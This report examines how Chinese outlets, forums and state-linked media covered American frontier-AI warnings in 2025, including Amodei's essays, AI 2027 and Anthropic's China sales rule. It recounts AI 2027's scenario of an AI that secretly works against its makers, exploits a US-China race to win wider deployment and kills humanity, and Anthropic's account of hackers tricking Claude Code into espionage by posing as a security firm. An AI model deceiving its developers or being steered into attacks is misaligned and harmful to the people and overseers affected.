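# Chinese responses to American warnings about frontier AI in 2025

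## The American warnings and the Chinese platforms on which they were read

In 2025, American AI companies, researchers and forecasters published warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. They wrote that these models might help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that later versions might escape human control. Many of them also wrote about China, mostly as a rival that the United States must stay ahead of. Chinese researchers, technology writers, forum users and state-linked media (outlets that belong to the Chinese party-state, work for it or are close to it) responded to the warnings differently. Some reported them neutrally, some shared the worry, some dismissed it as science fiction, and some saw the warnings as cover for an effort to hold China back (the anti-China reading).

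Two independent claims recur in the American texts: that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the US must keep its lead over China. Someone who fears a catastrophe may conclude that Washington and Beijing should slow down together, and someone may want the US to stay ahead for ordinary military or commercial reasons without thinking AI is dangerous in itself.

### Six American texts, January to November 2025

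In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on some tasks at a lower cost. Shares in Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, responded within days with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, defending US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

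His argument depends on the number of chips China can get. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of them and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China also got them, it might direct more talent and capital to military uses and take a commanding lead. If it did not, the US and its allies would have such systems to themselves, possibly for a long time, because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei held that only well-enforced export controls could decide between these outcomes. DeepSeek's low costs did not change his view, because the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by roughly a factor of four each year.

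The essay warns about a Chinese government with powerful AI, but not about AI escaping control or causing a catastrophe on its own. Amodei distinguished that government from DeepSeek's engineers, writing "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries", though he considered them "beholden to an authoritarian government". He added in a footnote that China should also enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

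Amodei connected the two claims a few days later in an interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Schneider asked how someone who had warned against an AI race could favour export controls. Amodei answered that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down, and every proposed American safety law would meet the objection that China will jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". If the US were two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its systems safe. Export controls, he argued, would widen the lead without forcing American companies to go faster. He admitted that the plan involved real trade-offs and might be futile.

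Amodei was sceptical that the US and China could agree to go slowly, though he wanted the US to try. One law could bind all the Western companies, he said, but nothing comparable could bind two rival states. He conceded that the existing arguments for catastrophic danger were nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers pause, and he told those who wanted a pause to produce better evidence. His case for the controls therefore did not depend on proof of the danger, since it rested at least as much on what he expected an authoritarian state to do with the technology.

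Amodei also had advice for DeepSeek, whose model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests at refusing to give out information on biological weapons. He did not think current models were dangerous in this respect, but expected that later ones might be. He hoped DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the US or, failing that, take the risks seriously. When Schneider asked what Chinese nationals studying in the West should make of this, Amodei said he had no quarrel with researchers anywhere. His concern was "about a form of government and how they'll use the technology". Schneider replied that the interview was now "definitely not going viral in China".

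*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March, treats superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper names three threats: rival states, terrorists, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that loss of control would be likely if a country let AI systems improve AI at full speed. Under their proposed answer, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that reaches for sole dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by striking its data centres, and this threat should deter every state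 from trying.

The logic applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, and the three authors reject an American project to monopolize superintelligence. They still want a strategy to ensure that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront", and they recommend making advanced chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan. The paper therefore makes both claims, but it makes the second less strongly than Amodei does.

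*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent, month by month. In 2026 the Chinese leadership places the country's AI research under state direction. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which are the numbers needed to run it. By September OpenBrain has a system that secretly works against its makers. This is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The safety team wants to shelve the system, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other the Americans slow down, regain control, and strike a bargain with a Chinese superintelligence that is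 also misaligned.

*AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". One lesson in the forecasters' summary is that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. In the first ending, the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely. The need for an American lead appears in the story mainly as a belief held by frightened officials, with terrible results. A Chinese reader may still object that the Chinese state is cast as the thief, although China also seeks an arms control treaty in the story and American diplomats let the matter drop.

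Anthropic addressed China again on 4 September, this time with a commercial rule. Its terms already prohibited the use of its products in China and certain other places, but companies from those places still got access, for example through subsidiaries abroad. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the prohibition to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The rule applies to all unsupported regions, but China is the only country that Anthropic names as an example.

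One reason Anthropic gave was that laws can compel companies to share data or assist intelligence services, whatever the people working there may prefer. Another was distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, which it feared could help Chinese competitors catch up. The notice contains the phrase "adversarial nations like China", which Yao Shunyu, a researcher at the company, later cited among his reasons for leaving. The phrase describes a nation as the adversary, whereas Amodei had objected to a form of government. The notice does not mention loss of control, but its wording makes keeping the technology out of Chinese hands part of safety. In the closing paragraph, Anthropic wrote that "the safety and security of AI development" depends on preventing "misuse by authoritarian adversaries".

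The last of the six texts, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described an actual attack. In mid-September the company had detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. The attackers had split their work into harmless-looking pieces and told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The model also made things up, including login details that did not work.

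Anthropic attributed the operation "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 in its full report. It did not publish the evidence for this attribution, so outside readers could not check it. Anthropic used the case to argue that AI had lowered the barriers to serious cyberattacks and that defenders should adopt it too. It made no argument about an American lead in either version of the report.

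Four of these six texts came from Anthropic or its chief executive, Amodei. They do not represent American opinion as a whole. Nvidia, for example, argued that the chip controls mainly create customers for its Chinese competitor Huawei, and Schneider put this argument to Amodei in the interview. But a Chinese reader who followed Anthropic through the year saw a company with a reputation for caution about AI argue in January and September for restrictions on China, while saying almost nothing about AI escaping human control.

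### One word for safety and security

Translation made the two claims harder to distinguish. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or protection against accidents, and security, or protection against enemies. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, national security is *guojia anquan*, and *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean either AI safety or AI security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a change of emphasis, but the two names are identical in a word-for-word Chinese translation.

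Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety company. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese reader may well take an "AI *anquan* company" for a national defence firm. The phrase "safety and security" in the September notice likewise becomes a single word unless the translator adds something. Translators into English must also choose between meanings, because a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind data leaks, political content, dependence on foreign chips or an AI system that no one can stop. Chinese writers who want to be precise use narrower terms, such as *shikong* (失控) for loss of control and *duiqi* (对齐) for alignment. Where only *anquan* appears, readers have to infer the meaning from context, which is sometimes not enough to settle it.

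### Where Chinese readers met the warnings

Few people in China read these texts in the original. The state's filtering system blocks YouTube, X and many Western news sites for anyone without special software, and *AI 2027* is a long read even for a native English speaker. Most readers relied on a Chinese summary, very often from a WeChat public account.

WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, has more than a billion users. Individuals, companies and outlets publish articles there through channels called public accounts, and followers share them in private chats. AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two commercial technology outlets, reach much of their audience this way. Both turn new papers, product launches and blog posts from abroad into Chinese articles, often within a day. AI Era favours dramatic headlines, while Synced is somewhat closer to a trade journal for researchers and engineers. Other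 sites often republish the same article, so ten copies may reflect a single editor's judgement. Reach is also hard to measure because WeChat displays every view count above 100,000 as "100,000+".

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site like Quora. Many of its users are programmers, students and academics, and some AI researchers answer under their own names. Readers vote answers up or down, which makes Zhihu the best of these platforms for finding long arguments and replies to them. Weibo is a microblog like X. Journalists, celebrities, nationalist commentators and state media post there, and a public list of trending topics directs users' attention from hour to hour.

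On Bilibili, a video site with a young audience, amateur and professional presenters explain foreign technology news at length, while viewers' comments run across the picture. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, began as an app for shopping and lifestyle tips. Its users post pictures with short texts, and by 2025 they included many students and engineers, some of them Chinese people living overseas. None of these platforms has users who represent the whole population, and people who write about superintelligence on Zhihu would be unusual in any country.

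### What an outside observer can and cannot see

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users publish, so the platforms run keyword filters and employ large numbers of reviewers. A platform can reject a post, delete it, hide it from search results, or leave it visible only to its author, who may not notice for some time. In serious cases it closes the account. Users must register with their real identity, and since 2022 the large platforms have displayed the province or country each user posts from.

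Technology outlets are also subject to 2017 regulations that require a licence to publish news or commentary on politics, diplomacy or military affairs online. Private companies may generally only reprint such news from approved sources. An outlet can therefore summarise a forecast about AI fairly safely, but it takes a much greater risk if it describes a plot in which the General Secretary takes over the AI industry and Chinese spies steal from an American company. Many Chinese summaries of *AI 2027* left China out, and editorial caution is one plausible explanation. Editors and users know roughly where the limits are and censor themselves, omitting sensitive material without being ordered to.

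When a WeChat article is deleted, a notice usually appears in its place, with different wording depending on whether the platform removed the article for a violation or the author withdrew it. A withdrawal may not be voluntary, since authors sometimes withdraw an article after a warning. Self-censorship leaves no notice. Comment sections can also mislead, because the owner of a public account can choose which comments other readers see.

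This pressure is uneven, which skews the evidence. A Chinese user can mock an American company at almost no risk, but could lose the account for publicly agreeing with Amodei's remark about China's form of government. An observer who counts posts will therefore tend to find many with the anti-China reading and almost none defending the American view of Beijing, whatever people say in private. The danger of AI itself is a permitted subject, which Chinese officials and scientists discuss in public, so when a Chinese writer doesn't mention it, lack of interest or disbelief is a reasonable guess. But an observer can infer very little about what the writer thinks of a paragraph about the Communist Party from the fact that he or she skipped it.

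## What Chinese coverage reported and what it left out

Chinese technology media covered the American warnings extensively, usually without saying whether they agreed and often without mentioning China. The evidence comes mainly from two small content analyses, one from the days after *AI 2027* came out and one from about a year later.

The earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), is a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The analysts searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and selected nine items from 4 to 6 April 2025. They described each item in detail but calculated no percentages. They thanked two of the *AI 2027* forecasters for comments, so the study is not fully independent of its subject.

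Calvin Duff carried out the later analysis during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and published it in AI Frontiers in May 2026 as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. He collected mainland Chinese sources on four essays. Two were *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027*, both from 2025. The third was *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for an American AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The fourth was *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's long survey of the dangers of powerful AI, which names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat.

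### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Duff found six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*, 13 on *Situational Awareness* and more than 20 on each of the other two. Some of the attention had little to do with AI risk. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making a lot of money.

Of Duff's 61 primary sources, 85% (about 52) had a neutral framing, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. Duff doesn't report how many of the other nine or so were for the essay and how many against. Only 43% of the 61 (about 26) mentioned competition between the US and China, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for articles on *AI 2027* and 18% for articles on *The Adolescence of Technology*. Duff gives no exact counts for these two essays, but 12 of 20 and 4 of 22 would fit his percentages and his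 total. If those counts are right, about 10 of the 19 articles on the other two essays mentioned the competition.

Duff's figures come from only 61 sources. If these were a random sample of all Chinese coverage, the true share that mentioned the competition could be anywhere from about 31% to 55%, and the neutral share from about 74% to 92%. The difference between *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* is more reliable, since chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred. But the sources are not a random sample. Duff explains little about how he found them or decided what counted as neutral, and Chinese sites copy from each other, so the articles are not fully independent. His figures support the claim that most of the coverage he found was neutral and that a large part of it didn't mention the rivalry, but they are too imprecise to distinguish, say, 43%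 from 50%.

An article's failure to mention China does not always show that someone deliberately cut it out. Duff calls US-China competition a central theme of all four essays. That is plainly true of *AI 2027*, which is hard to summarise without mentioning the race. But Amodei's essay, which runs to about 19,000 words, sorts the dangers into five groups, and China matters mainly to the group about seizing power. A short summary could concentrate on bioweapons and lost jobs with no intent to avoid China. Measuring how much of the omission is specific to Chinese coverage would require the same count for American or European summaries. A reader of the LessWrong post asked for this comparison, but neither study includes one.

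*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a larger content analysis, compares news coverage of AI risks in six world regions. Threats to human existence got the most emphasis in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, against 6.7% in North America. The study doesn't cover Chinese reactions to American essays, but it shows that such threats are a small part of AI news even in the West. Duff chose his sources because they discussed four essays about superintelligence, so his percentages don't measure how much of Chinese AI news dealt with the subject.

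### A few hundred views or a million readers

The two studies seem to disagree about the size of the audience. Most of Duff's sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. He estimated that total readership was probably over a million for both *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two essays. The LessWrong analysts described engagement with *AI 2027* as consistently low, but most of the difference arises because they looked at only nine items.

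| Item on *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Recorded audience | What it contains about China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Era article, also on Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Nothing in its timeline |
| Zhihu thread | 155,480 views | Long arguments about the rivalry |
| Bilibili video by the user 7okis | 105 views | Most of the early plot |
| Bilibili excerpt from an interview with two of the forecasters | 844 views | Nothing; it stops before that part |
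| Weibo post by an account affiliated with Peking University | Not given | A brief mention of the race |
| Blog post by Liu Wei | Not given | State control of AI research, the theft, the race |
| Post on Juejin | 24 views | The race, the theft, Taiwan |
| Tencent News post by Liu Pangpang | One like, one comment | One joke, but no rivalry |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | Not given | Nothing |

The two videos and the Juejin post had fewer than a thousand views between them, while the Zhihu thread alone had more than 150,000. The analysts had no figure for the AI Era article, but AI Era has millions of followers and two large sites also carried the piece. "Low engagement" therefore fairly describes the small blogs and videos, but not the coverage as a whole. Duff had more than twice as many items on *AI 2027*, and by 2026 they had been online for months. Time probably mattered less than the choice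 of items, at least on Zhihu, where Duff found nearly 200,000 views for threads on *AI 2027*, not much more than one thread had in its first days.

Duff's figure of one million readers is an estimate. People who follow AI closely may have opened several of the articles and been counted more than once, and WeChat's public counter stops at 100,000 views per article. A million readers would be a large audience for a forecast about superintelligence, but they would make up only about a tenth of one percent of WeChat's users, which is little evidence of Chinese opinion in general.

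### How China disappeared from the summaries

AI Era published its article on *AI 2027* less than a day after the scenario's release. The headline was about a doomsday timeline in which AI takes over the world in 2027 and people become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The article had charts from the scenario, photographs of two of the forecasters and an eight-entry timeline, which the LessWrong analysts translated in full. The timeline starts in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI. Programming is automated in early 2026, and AI takes over some jobs late that year. In 2027 AI learns to improve itself and overtakes human researchers, and by December it is consolidating power while people have only a few months left to control their own future.

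This list doesn't mention China. It skips from early to late 2026, leaving out the point where the Chinese leadership takes charge of the country's AI research, and then to March 2027, leaving out the theft of the American model in February. AI Era also dropped a harmless entry about the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025, so it was shortening the scenario as well. But it kept the warning that people may lose control of AI and removed the rivalry that makes the American company hurry in the original, so readers of the Chinese timeline would have little idea why nobody stops it.

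The article then appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a state-owned news site, so the versions in all three mainstream outlets came from a single edit. The headline gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, when it has 71. Several other Chinese items repeat the mistake, including the Yumiok post, which doesn't mention China either. The LessWrong analysts took the repeated error as a sign of copying. If they are right, some writers who omitted China may not have been hiding anything, because they were summarising a summary that had already left it out.

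The interview on Bilibili is a more doubtful case. A Bilibili account added Chinese subtitles to the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation between the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and two of the forecasters, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo. This excerpt covers the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, the limits of current language models and the possibility of very fast progress. It ends before the sections on racing China, government control of AI companies and misalignment, and the account never uploaded the rest. The LessWrong analysts suspected censorship, but the missing part also includes a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which is hardly a sensitive topic, and people in China discuss misalignment openly. The excerpt is also consistent with the subtitler tiring of the work after a quarter of the conversation.

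The other Bilibili video, by 7okis, is a walkthrough of *AI 2027* that mostly translates and summarises it. He keeps most of the early scenes about China but skips the protests against the Chinese government in the slowdown ending. He leaves out the other ending and tells viewers to look it up themselves.

Coverage of *The Adolescence of Technology* contains clearer evidence of deliberate editing, because some writers changed individual words. Duff found that a Chinese headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another Chinese account summarised Amodei's warning about the Chinese government as a general warning about people who misuse AI to seize power. The financial news site Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the CCP.

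In the original, Amodei ranks the actors that worry him by the severity of the threat, with the CCP at the top. The English version of Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) omits the CCP but keeps the phrase about severity, so the list begins with democratic countries that compete in AI. A reader would reasonably conclude that Amodei fears democracies most, although the same paragraph argues for arming them with AI against authoritarian states.

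There may be a second cut, although Duff describes the rest of the essay as intact. The translation refers back to three tools for seizing power but lists only two, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A later sentence mentions AI surveillance as if the essay had already introduced it, so the missing tool is probably surveillance. Yet Wallstreetcn kept a remark that drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan, and its introduction reports Amodei's call for strict controls on chip exports. Most Chinese readers could guess which country he meant. Whoever edited the translation seems to have worried more about direct criticism of the Party and its methods than about geopolitics in general.

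### Neutral coverage and agreement

Duff describes the overall pattern as one of "serious, sympathetic engagement". His material supports "serious" well, but a count of neutral articles is not enough to support "sympathetic", because a journalist can summarise an argument faithfully while thinking it is nonsense or having no opinion.

He has some examples of warmth. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant" in its summary of *The Adolescence of Technology*. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing where to have dinner, unaware that the front has already gone over a cliff. But a few vivid examples don't establish how common the feeling was, and AI Era has a commercial reason to make any forecast of doom sound as urgent as possible. Its article on *AI 2027* described some of the forecasters' views as quite extreme and reported that some experts found the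 scenario unscientific and unrealistic. It ended with critics, including Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI.

Writers who took a position on *AI 2027* in the first days disagreed. The Weibo account affiliated with Peking University presented it as a serious projection, not science fiction, while the Juejin post has "A Science Fiction Article" in its title. Liu Pangpang found the scenario scare-mongering but worth reading. In the most thorough of the blog posts, Liu Wei argued that the forecasters had overlooked limits on energy and data. He compared their dates with slower forecasts from AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

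The omissions also make it harder to infer sympathy from the coverage. If only about four of 22 sources on *The Adolescence of Technology* mentioned the competition with China, then most of the friendly or neutral coverage left out part of Amodei's argument. That coverage is evidence that Chinese editors considered his account of AI's dangers worth publishing, but not of how their readers would have responded to his view of the CCP, which they never saw. Readers who had the full text of *AI 2027* were often less friendly, and many on Zhihu objected to its portrayal of China.

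In September 2026, Amodei published another essay, which called for slower development of advanced AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times responded with an editorial calling his argument a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). This is another reason not to treat polite summaries of Amodei's earlier essay as a sign that his programme would be welcome in China. However, one editorial about a different essay doesn't refute Duff's findings, and a state-backed paper is a poor guide to what AI Era's followers think.

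Some of Duff's conclusions hold despite this objection because they don't depend on agreement. He argues that American and Chinese experts who meet for talks can probably assume that their counterparts know the basic scenarios, at least if those counterparts follow technology. Neutral summaries are enough to give them that knowledge. He also hopes that Chinese developers will be less likely to build advanced systems without having heard of loss of control. To explain how articles could affect policy, he relies on research by Matt Sheehan, who found that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into the making of AI regulation. This makes influence plausible, but Duff's counts don't identify any official or engineer who read the articles or acted on them.

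### Who left China out, and why

Both studies favour self-censorship as an explanation, and both note that readers in China could open the original texts without special software. The *AI 2027* website was accessible even though it describes a coup against the CCP and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. The LessWrong analysts suggested that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, which an English scenario with few Chinese readers is unlikely to do. A Chinese editor with a large following has more to lose, which would explain why a mainstream outlet published a more cautious version than the state's filters required.

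This explanation fits the differences between the nine items fairly well. The Juejin post covered the theft and even Taiwan, but it was labeled science fiction and almost nobody read it. Liu Wei wrote about the rivalry at length, but used the nickname "East Big" (*Dongda*, 东大) instead of China's usual name. He publishes on WordPress, which is hard to use from inside China, so he may well live abroad. The Zhihu thread is an exception because it was popular and full of arguments about China, although each user risked only their own account.

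Writers rarely admit to self-censorship, but Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, did in September 2026. He wrote on his WeChat blog that AI might lead to communism, with a much higher standard of living for everybody, then broke off and explained in brackets that he was worried about getting the post past the censors. ChinaTalk translated the passage in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. This single remark is from a later year and doesn't concern the American warnings, but it shows that a Chinese AI researcher may cut short even a favourable sentence about communism.

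The platforms' automatic filters are another possible cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one that blocked even a private joke about Xi Jinping on WeChat. A filter can remove a text, but it can't replace "CCP" with "large state entities" or close the gap in a timeline. A person has to make those edits, perhaps after a filter blocked an earlier version that outsiders never see.

Duff adds that readers of technology accounts may care more about new AI than about geopolitics. This could explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay about deterrence between states, attracted only six articles, and why some short summaries never mention China. It does not explain well why Wallstreetcn translated almost all of a very long essay but left out one paragraph. Nor did Chinese outlets always avoid international politics. In April 2026 several sites carried a commentary on a panel about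 AI risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. The commentary emphasised his proposal for a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. Chinese outlets evidently found it easier to write about cooperation between the powers than about an American author's case against the CCP.

An official instruction is the hardest explanation to test. A general order to keep China out of such articles would probably have produced more uniform results than 26 mentions in 61 sources, and Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of the choices. But officials could have instructed a single outlet, and outsiders could not tell the result from an editor's own caution. The LessWrong analysts left this possibility open for the AI Era article. Caution best explains the altered words and the missing paragraph in Wallstreetcn, while copying and lack of space may explain many of the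 plainer omissions.

The LessWrong analysts also hoped to learn something about the Chinese government from these patterns. They expected that if Beijing came to see AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as an urgent matter of national security, it would block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control over discussion at home and spread an official account of China's ambitions. The continued circulation of *AI 2027* might then mean that Beijing did not yet see AGI this way. Duff found all four essays still accessible a year later and saw no coherent official line on the subject. But the analysts attributed the lack of blocking to low readership, and if they were right, open access is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks of AGI. Self-censorship is also weak evidence, because a Chinese editor would hesitate to print an attack on the Party in an essay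 about any subject.

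## The charge that American safety talk is a campaign against China

Most of the articles that Duff and the LessWrong analysts collected said little about the rivalry between the US and China. Other Chinese writers focused on it and argued that American companies talk about safety to hold China back, but their accusations differed. Some said the US uses safety as a shield for its dominance in technology. Others saw a company fending off a cheap competitor or lobbying Washington, and some complained of a double standard. A few thought Amodei's fear of AI was sincere but still served American policy against China. Evidence for one of these accusations may not support another, since a company that applies a double standard can still be right about a danger, and Amodei's warnings could hurt Chinese rivals even if he means them.

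### Five replies to an interview

The earliest examples are replies to Amodei's interview with Jordan Schneider in February 2025. Several WeChat accounts published full translations, including the remarks on export controls and on China's form of government, although Schneider had joked that the interview would not go viral in China. One translation disappeared, but others stayed up on WeChat and elsewhere, and someone posted a video of the whole conversation on Bilibili. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes five accounts that commented on the interview, four on WeChat and one on Weibo.

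ChinaTalk introduced the quotations as "a few examples" of the reactions its staff had seen. It didn't explain how they searched, how many articles they read or how large an audience each article had. They were bound to notice articles about their own interview, and angry passages are easier to quote. The quotations show that some technology and investment writers held the anti-China reading soon after the interview, but they don't show how common it was. They don't conflict with Duff's finding that 85% of his sources were neutral, because those sources mostly summarised long essays about AI, whereas the WeChat accounts were responding to an interview in which an American executive had talked about China for most of an hour.

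Even these five were not all hostile. Baoyu xp (宝玉xp) wrote on Weibo that Amodei still played down DeepSeek's achievements but had conceded that it might now be one of the few companies that can train frontier models. The post added that many X users thought he was accidentally advertising DeepSeek. ChinaTalk also saw articles that took his worries as a compliment, since nobody campaigns against an unimportant competitor.

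### Safety as a shield

The WeChat account AI趋势全天候 (roughly "AI Trends Around the Clock") summarised Amodei's criticism of DeepSeek fairly accurately. It said no one would deny that AI safety was important, but warned against people "using 'AI safety' as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Zhidongxi (智东西), a technology outlet, found Amodei's views rather extreme and thought he had openly exposed the thinking behind some American measures against China.

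The accusation is that the US wants to dominate AI and uses safety as a pretext. Amodei more or less grants the first part. He wrote in January 2025 that only the US and its allies should have the most powerful systems, at least for a time, and he called this a "unipolar world". The second part fits his texts badly, because he gave his political reasons openly and his January essay contains almost no safety argument. Zhidongxi's remark that he had exposed the logic is closer to what he wrote.

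The rule that Anthropic announced in September 2025 is much better evidence for the charge, because it restricts companies by who owns them, regardless of what they do. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary that uses Claude to write accounting software loses access just as a military contractor would. Anthropic's point about Chinese law and the intelligence services is a security argument. But Anthropic also listed among the dangers that such firms might "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the US and allied countries, and competition is not a safety problem in any ordinary sense. The notice ends by calling for technology to "serve US and allied strategic interests", one sentence after mentioning the safety and security of AI development.

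The rule also fits poorly with what Amodei had told ChinaTalk seven months earlier, when he described a way to share the benefits of AI with China while withholding its military uses. American companies would keep powerful models on their own servers and rent them to people in China for work on new drugs or energy production, but block requests about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. "That should happen," he said. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, and in September it also closed the route through foreign subsidiaries. Perhaps it had decided that it could not reliably tell harmless customers from the others, but Chinese companies still lost access for the uses he had said they should have.

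### A company fending off a competitor

Other critics thought the motive was money. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, an English essay by a Chinese technology writer, argues that Amodei needed to lower people's opinion of DeepSeek's R1 because Anthropic would soon have to launch a competing model and explain why it cost more. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 had shown that such models could be good and cheap, while Claude was among the most expensive models on the market. R1 had also learned to reason with little human feedback, and Amodei had helped invent the method of training models with human feedback.

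Amodei did have a commercial interest, and it may well have coloured his technical judgements. He wrote that R1 was much less interesting than DeepSeek's previous model. A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a LessWrong repost of the essay, had a similar suspicion and asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, an experimental version that some experts considered the more important result. The Chinese writer also made a good guess about Anthropic's plans. The company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model with built-in reasoning, in late February 2025.

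Amodei wanted chip controls before R1 existed, so rivalry with R1 cannot be why he wanted them. He had argued for them some weeks earlier in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed locking down the chip supply chain. GenAI Assembling concedes that he had called for stricter controls before, and bases its case on the timing and tone of the later call.

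It also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by claiming both that DeepSeek had smuggled chips and that the controls were working. The accusation is unfair, because the two claims are compatible. Amodei repeated an estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of three types. One type had been legal when DeepSeek bought it and another was still legal, so only the third had to be smuggled. He argued that the controls were designed to keep China from getting millions of chips, which are much harder to hide, and not to stop a purchase of that size. His prediction that they will keep China from getting millions may prove wrong.

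Anthropic's September rule is hard to explain by commercial motives alone because it cost the company money. Amodei told policymakers that month that the loss was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). That figure is the company's own. He denied that his support for chip controls was an attempt to manipulate the chip market and said that Anthropic applied the same principle to its own product. A firm may also give up sales today to slow a competitor or to please the government, so the loss rules out only a simple business motive.

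In June 2026, CGAIG, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, presented a fuller version of the commercial argument in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which first appeared on WeChat. Anthropic had just proposed that leading laboratories be able to slow down or pause together. The Fudan researchers pointed out that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before it published the proposal, and that safety was the main thing that distinguished its brand. The figures it used to warn of danger also served to advertise its models' capabilities to investors. The researchers added that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

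Much of this case came from Americans. The researchers quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, who thought Anthropic was using frightening stories to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. They also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had spoken of "fear-based marketing". Neither man was defending China. If Sacks is right, Anthropic is targeting several competitors, including American start-ups as well as China. Chinese and American writers can therefore agree most easily on the charge that Anthropic is acting out of commercial interest, but that charge gives the weakest support to the idea of a campaign against China in particular.

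### The double standard

The WeChat account 风投十年 ("Ten Years of Venture Capital") accused Amodei of "astonishing" double standards. It summarised him as saying that DeepSeek's model was unsafe, and that talented researchers had no future in China because they could not get the best chips, so they might as well come to the US. AI Trends Around the Clock also noted that he criticised DeepSeek's safety while welcoming its staff. ChinaTalk found several similar comments, some calling the invitation an attempt to drain China of talent.

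Amodei said his first hope was for DeepSeek's engineers to work in the US, but he did not say that researchers had no future in China. The account added that claim. Criticising a product is also consistent with wanting to hire the people who made it. His complaint was that DeepSeek's model had no protection at all against requests for information about biological weapons, a problem that better training can largely correct, whoever does it. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

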